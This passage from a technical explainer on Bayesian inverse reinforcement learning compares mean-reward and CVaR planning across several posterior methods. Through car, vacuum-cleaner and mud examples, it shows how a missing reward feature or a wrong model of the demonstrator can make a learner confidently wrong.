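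Caution did make the results more consistent. With 100 gridworlds, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation of the true scores was about 18 points for the mean-reward policies and 13 for the CVaR policies. A user who wants predictable performance could therefore prefer CVaR, even with an accurate posterior.

With QVIRL, caution lowered the true score by 3.9 points. If the errors are independent, this difference has a standard error of about 2.8, so it could be due to chance. The average over ValueWalk's posterior fell by almost 17 points, which is stronger evidence that caution hurt performance because the drop is 3.7 times its standard error.

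With AVRIL, caution raised the true score by 58.9 points, far more than chance could explain. Bajgar and colleagues don't give a reason. The mean-reward policy may have headed for the wrong cells, while the CVaR policy hedged between several candidate rewards, so any one mistake affected it less. But switching from AVRIL to QVIRL while still planning for the mean raised the score by 93 points, so a better posterior helped more than caution did. Caution also doesn't reliably make up for a flawed posterior, since QVIRL's was flawed too and caution didn't raise its score.

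### A car and a vacuum cleaner

Brown and colleagues argue that a designer should be able to adjust how cautious a robot is. In their examples, a car should slow down or change lanes when it detects an unfamiliar object, but a vacuum cleaner needs less caution around an unfamiliar floor pattern.

Different stakes alone don't require different criteria. Suppose the car loses 1 unit of reward by slowing down and 1,000 by hitting a solid object, while the vacuum cleaner loses 1 by leaving a patch of floor dirty and 20 by damaging it. If carrying on has a 1% chance of causing harm in both cases, its mean loss is 10 for the car and 0.2 for the vacuum cleaner, so a mean-reward planner slows the car and cleans the floor, as Brown and colleagues would want.

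The car, however, should slow down if the chance of harm is above 0.1%, whereas the vacuum cleaner should avoid the floor only if the chance is above 5%. A few demonstrations aren't enough to distinguish a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.2%, so the car's decision may depend almost entirely on the prior. Slowing down unnecessarily reduces the reward by 1, and hitting a solid object reduces it by 1,000, so it makes sense to allow for the prior being too optimistic. But if only one unfamiliar object in 10,000 is dangerous, slowing down for all of them loses ten times as much reward as the collision it prevents.

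The mean is a better target for the vacuum cleaner because the possible damage is small and the owner can notice it and correct the robot. A home also has many surfaces, so one wrong guess matters little. Brown and colleagues give the example of a worst-case planner that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. That robot would leave that patch dirty to avoid a danger that doesn't exist in a home.

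### What no criterion repairs

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety. It protects against uncertainty about the reward only among rewards the learner can represent. Giving extra weight to the bad cases can't help with a reward outside that set, because the learner assigns it zero probability.

For example, suppose driving fast is good on an empty road and dangerous near people. The designer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of two features, one for speed and one for being near people, so it can't make speed good in one place and bad in the other. The demonstrator drives fast in 90 choices on empty roads and slowly in 10 choices near people. With β = 1, a flat prior and choices that each end the task, the posterior for the weight on speed centres on about 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.33. The average over the lowest 1% of this distribution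 is still about 1.3, so a mean-reward planner and a highly cautious one would both drive fast past people. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would only narrow the posterior around the same value. Adding a feature for driving fast near people would fix the problem, if the designer thought of it.

A missing feature can also make the learner confident about something dangerous because it has seen demonstrations of something safe. If a vehicle's camera can't distinguish black ice from wet asphalt, every candidate reward assigns both surfaces the same value. After many demonstrated trips over wet asphalt, the learner becomes confident about ice too.

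A wrong model of the demonstrator can remove the correct reward almost as completely. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximise the total reward and isn't exploring, and that her policy doesn't change over time. A teacher who drives into mud to show what happens there breaks the first assumption. Suppose mud is equally likely to have a reward of +1 or −1, the road has a reward of 0, and β = 1. After five such demonstrations, the learner assigns a 99.3% probability to mud being good, and even the average reward over the worst 5% of cases favours driving through it. After ten, the average over the worst 1% does too.
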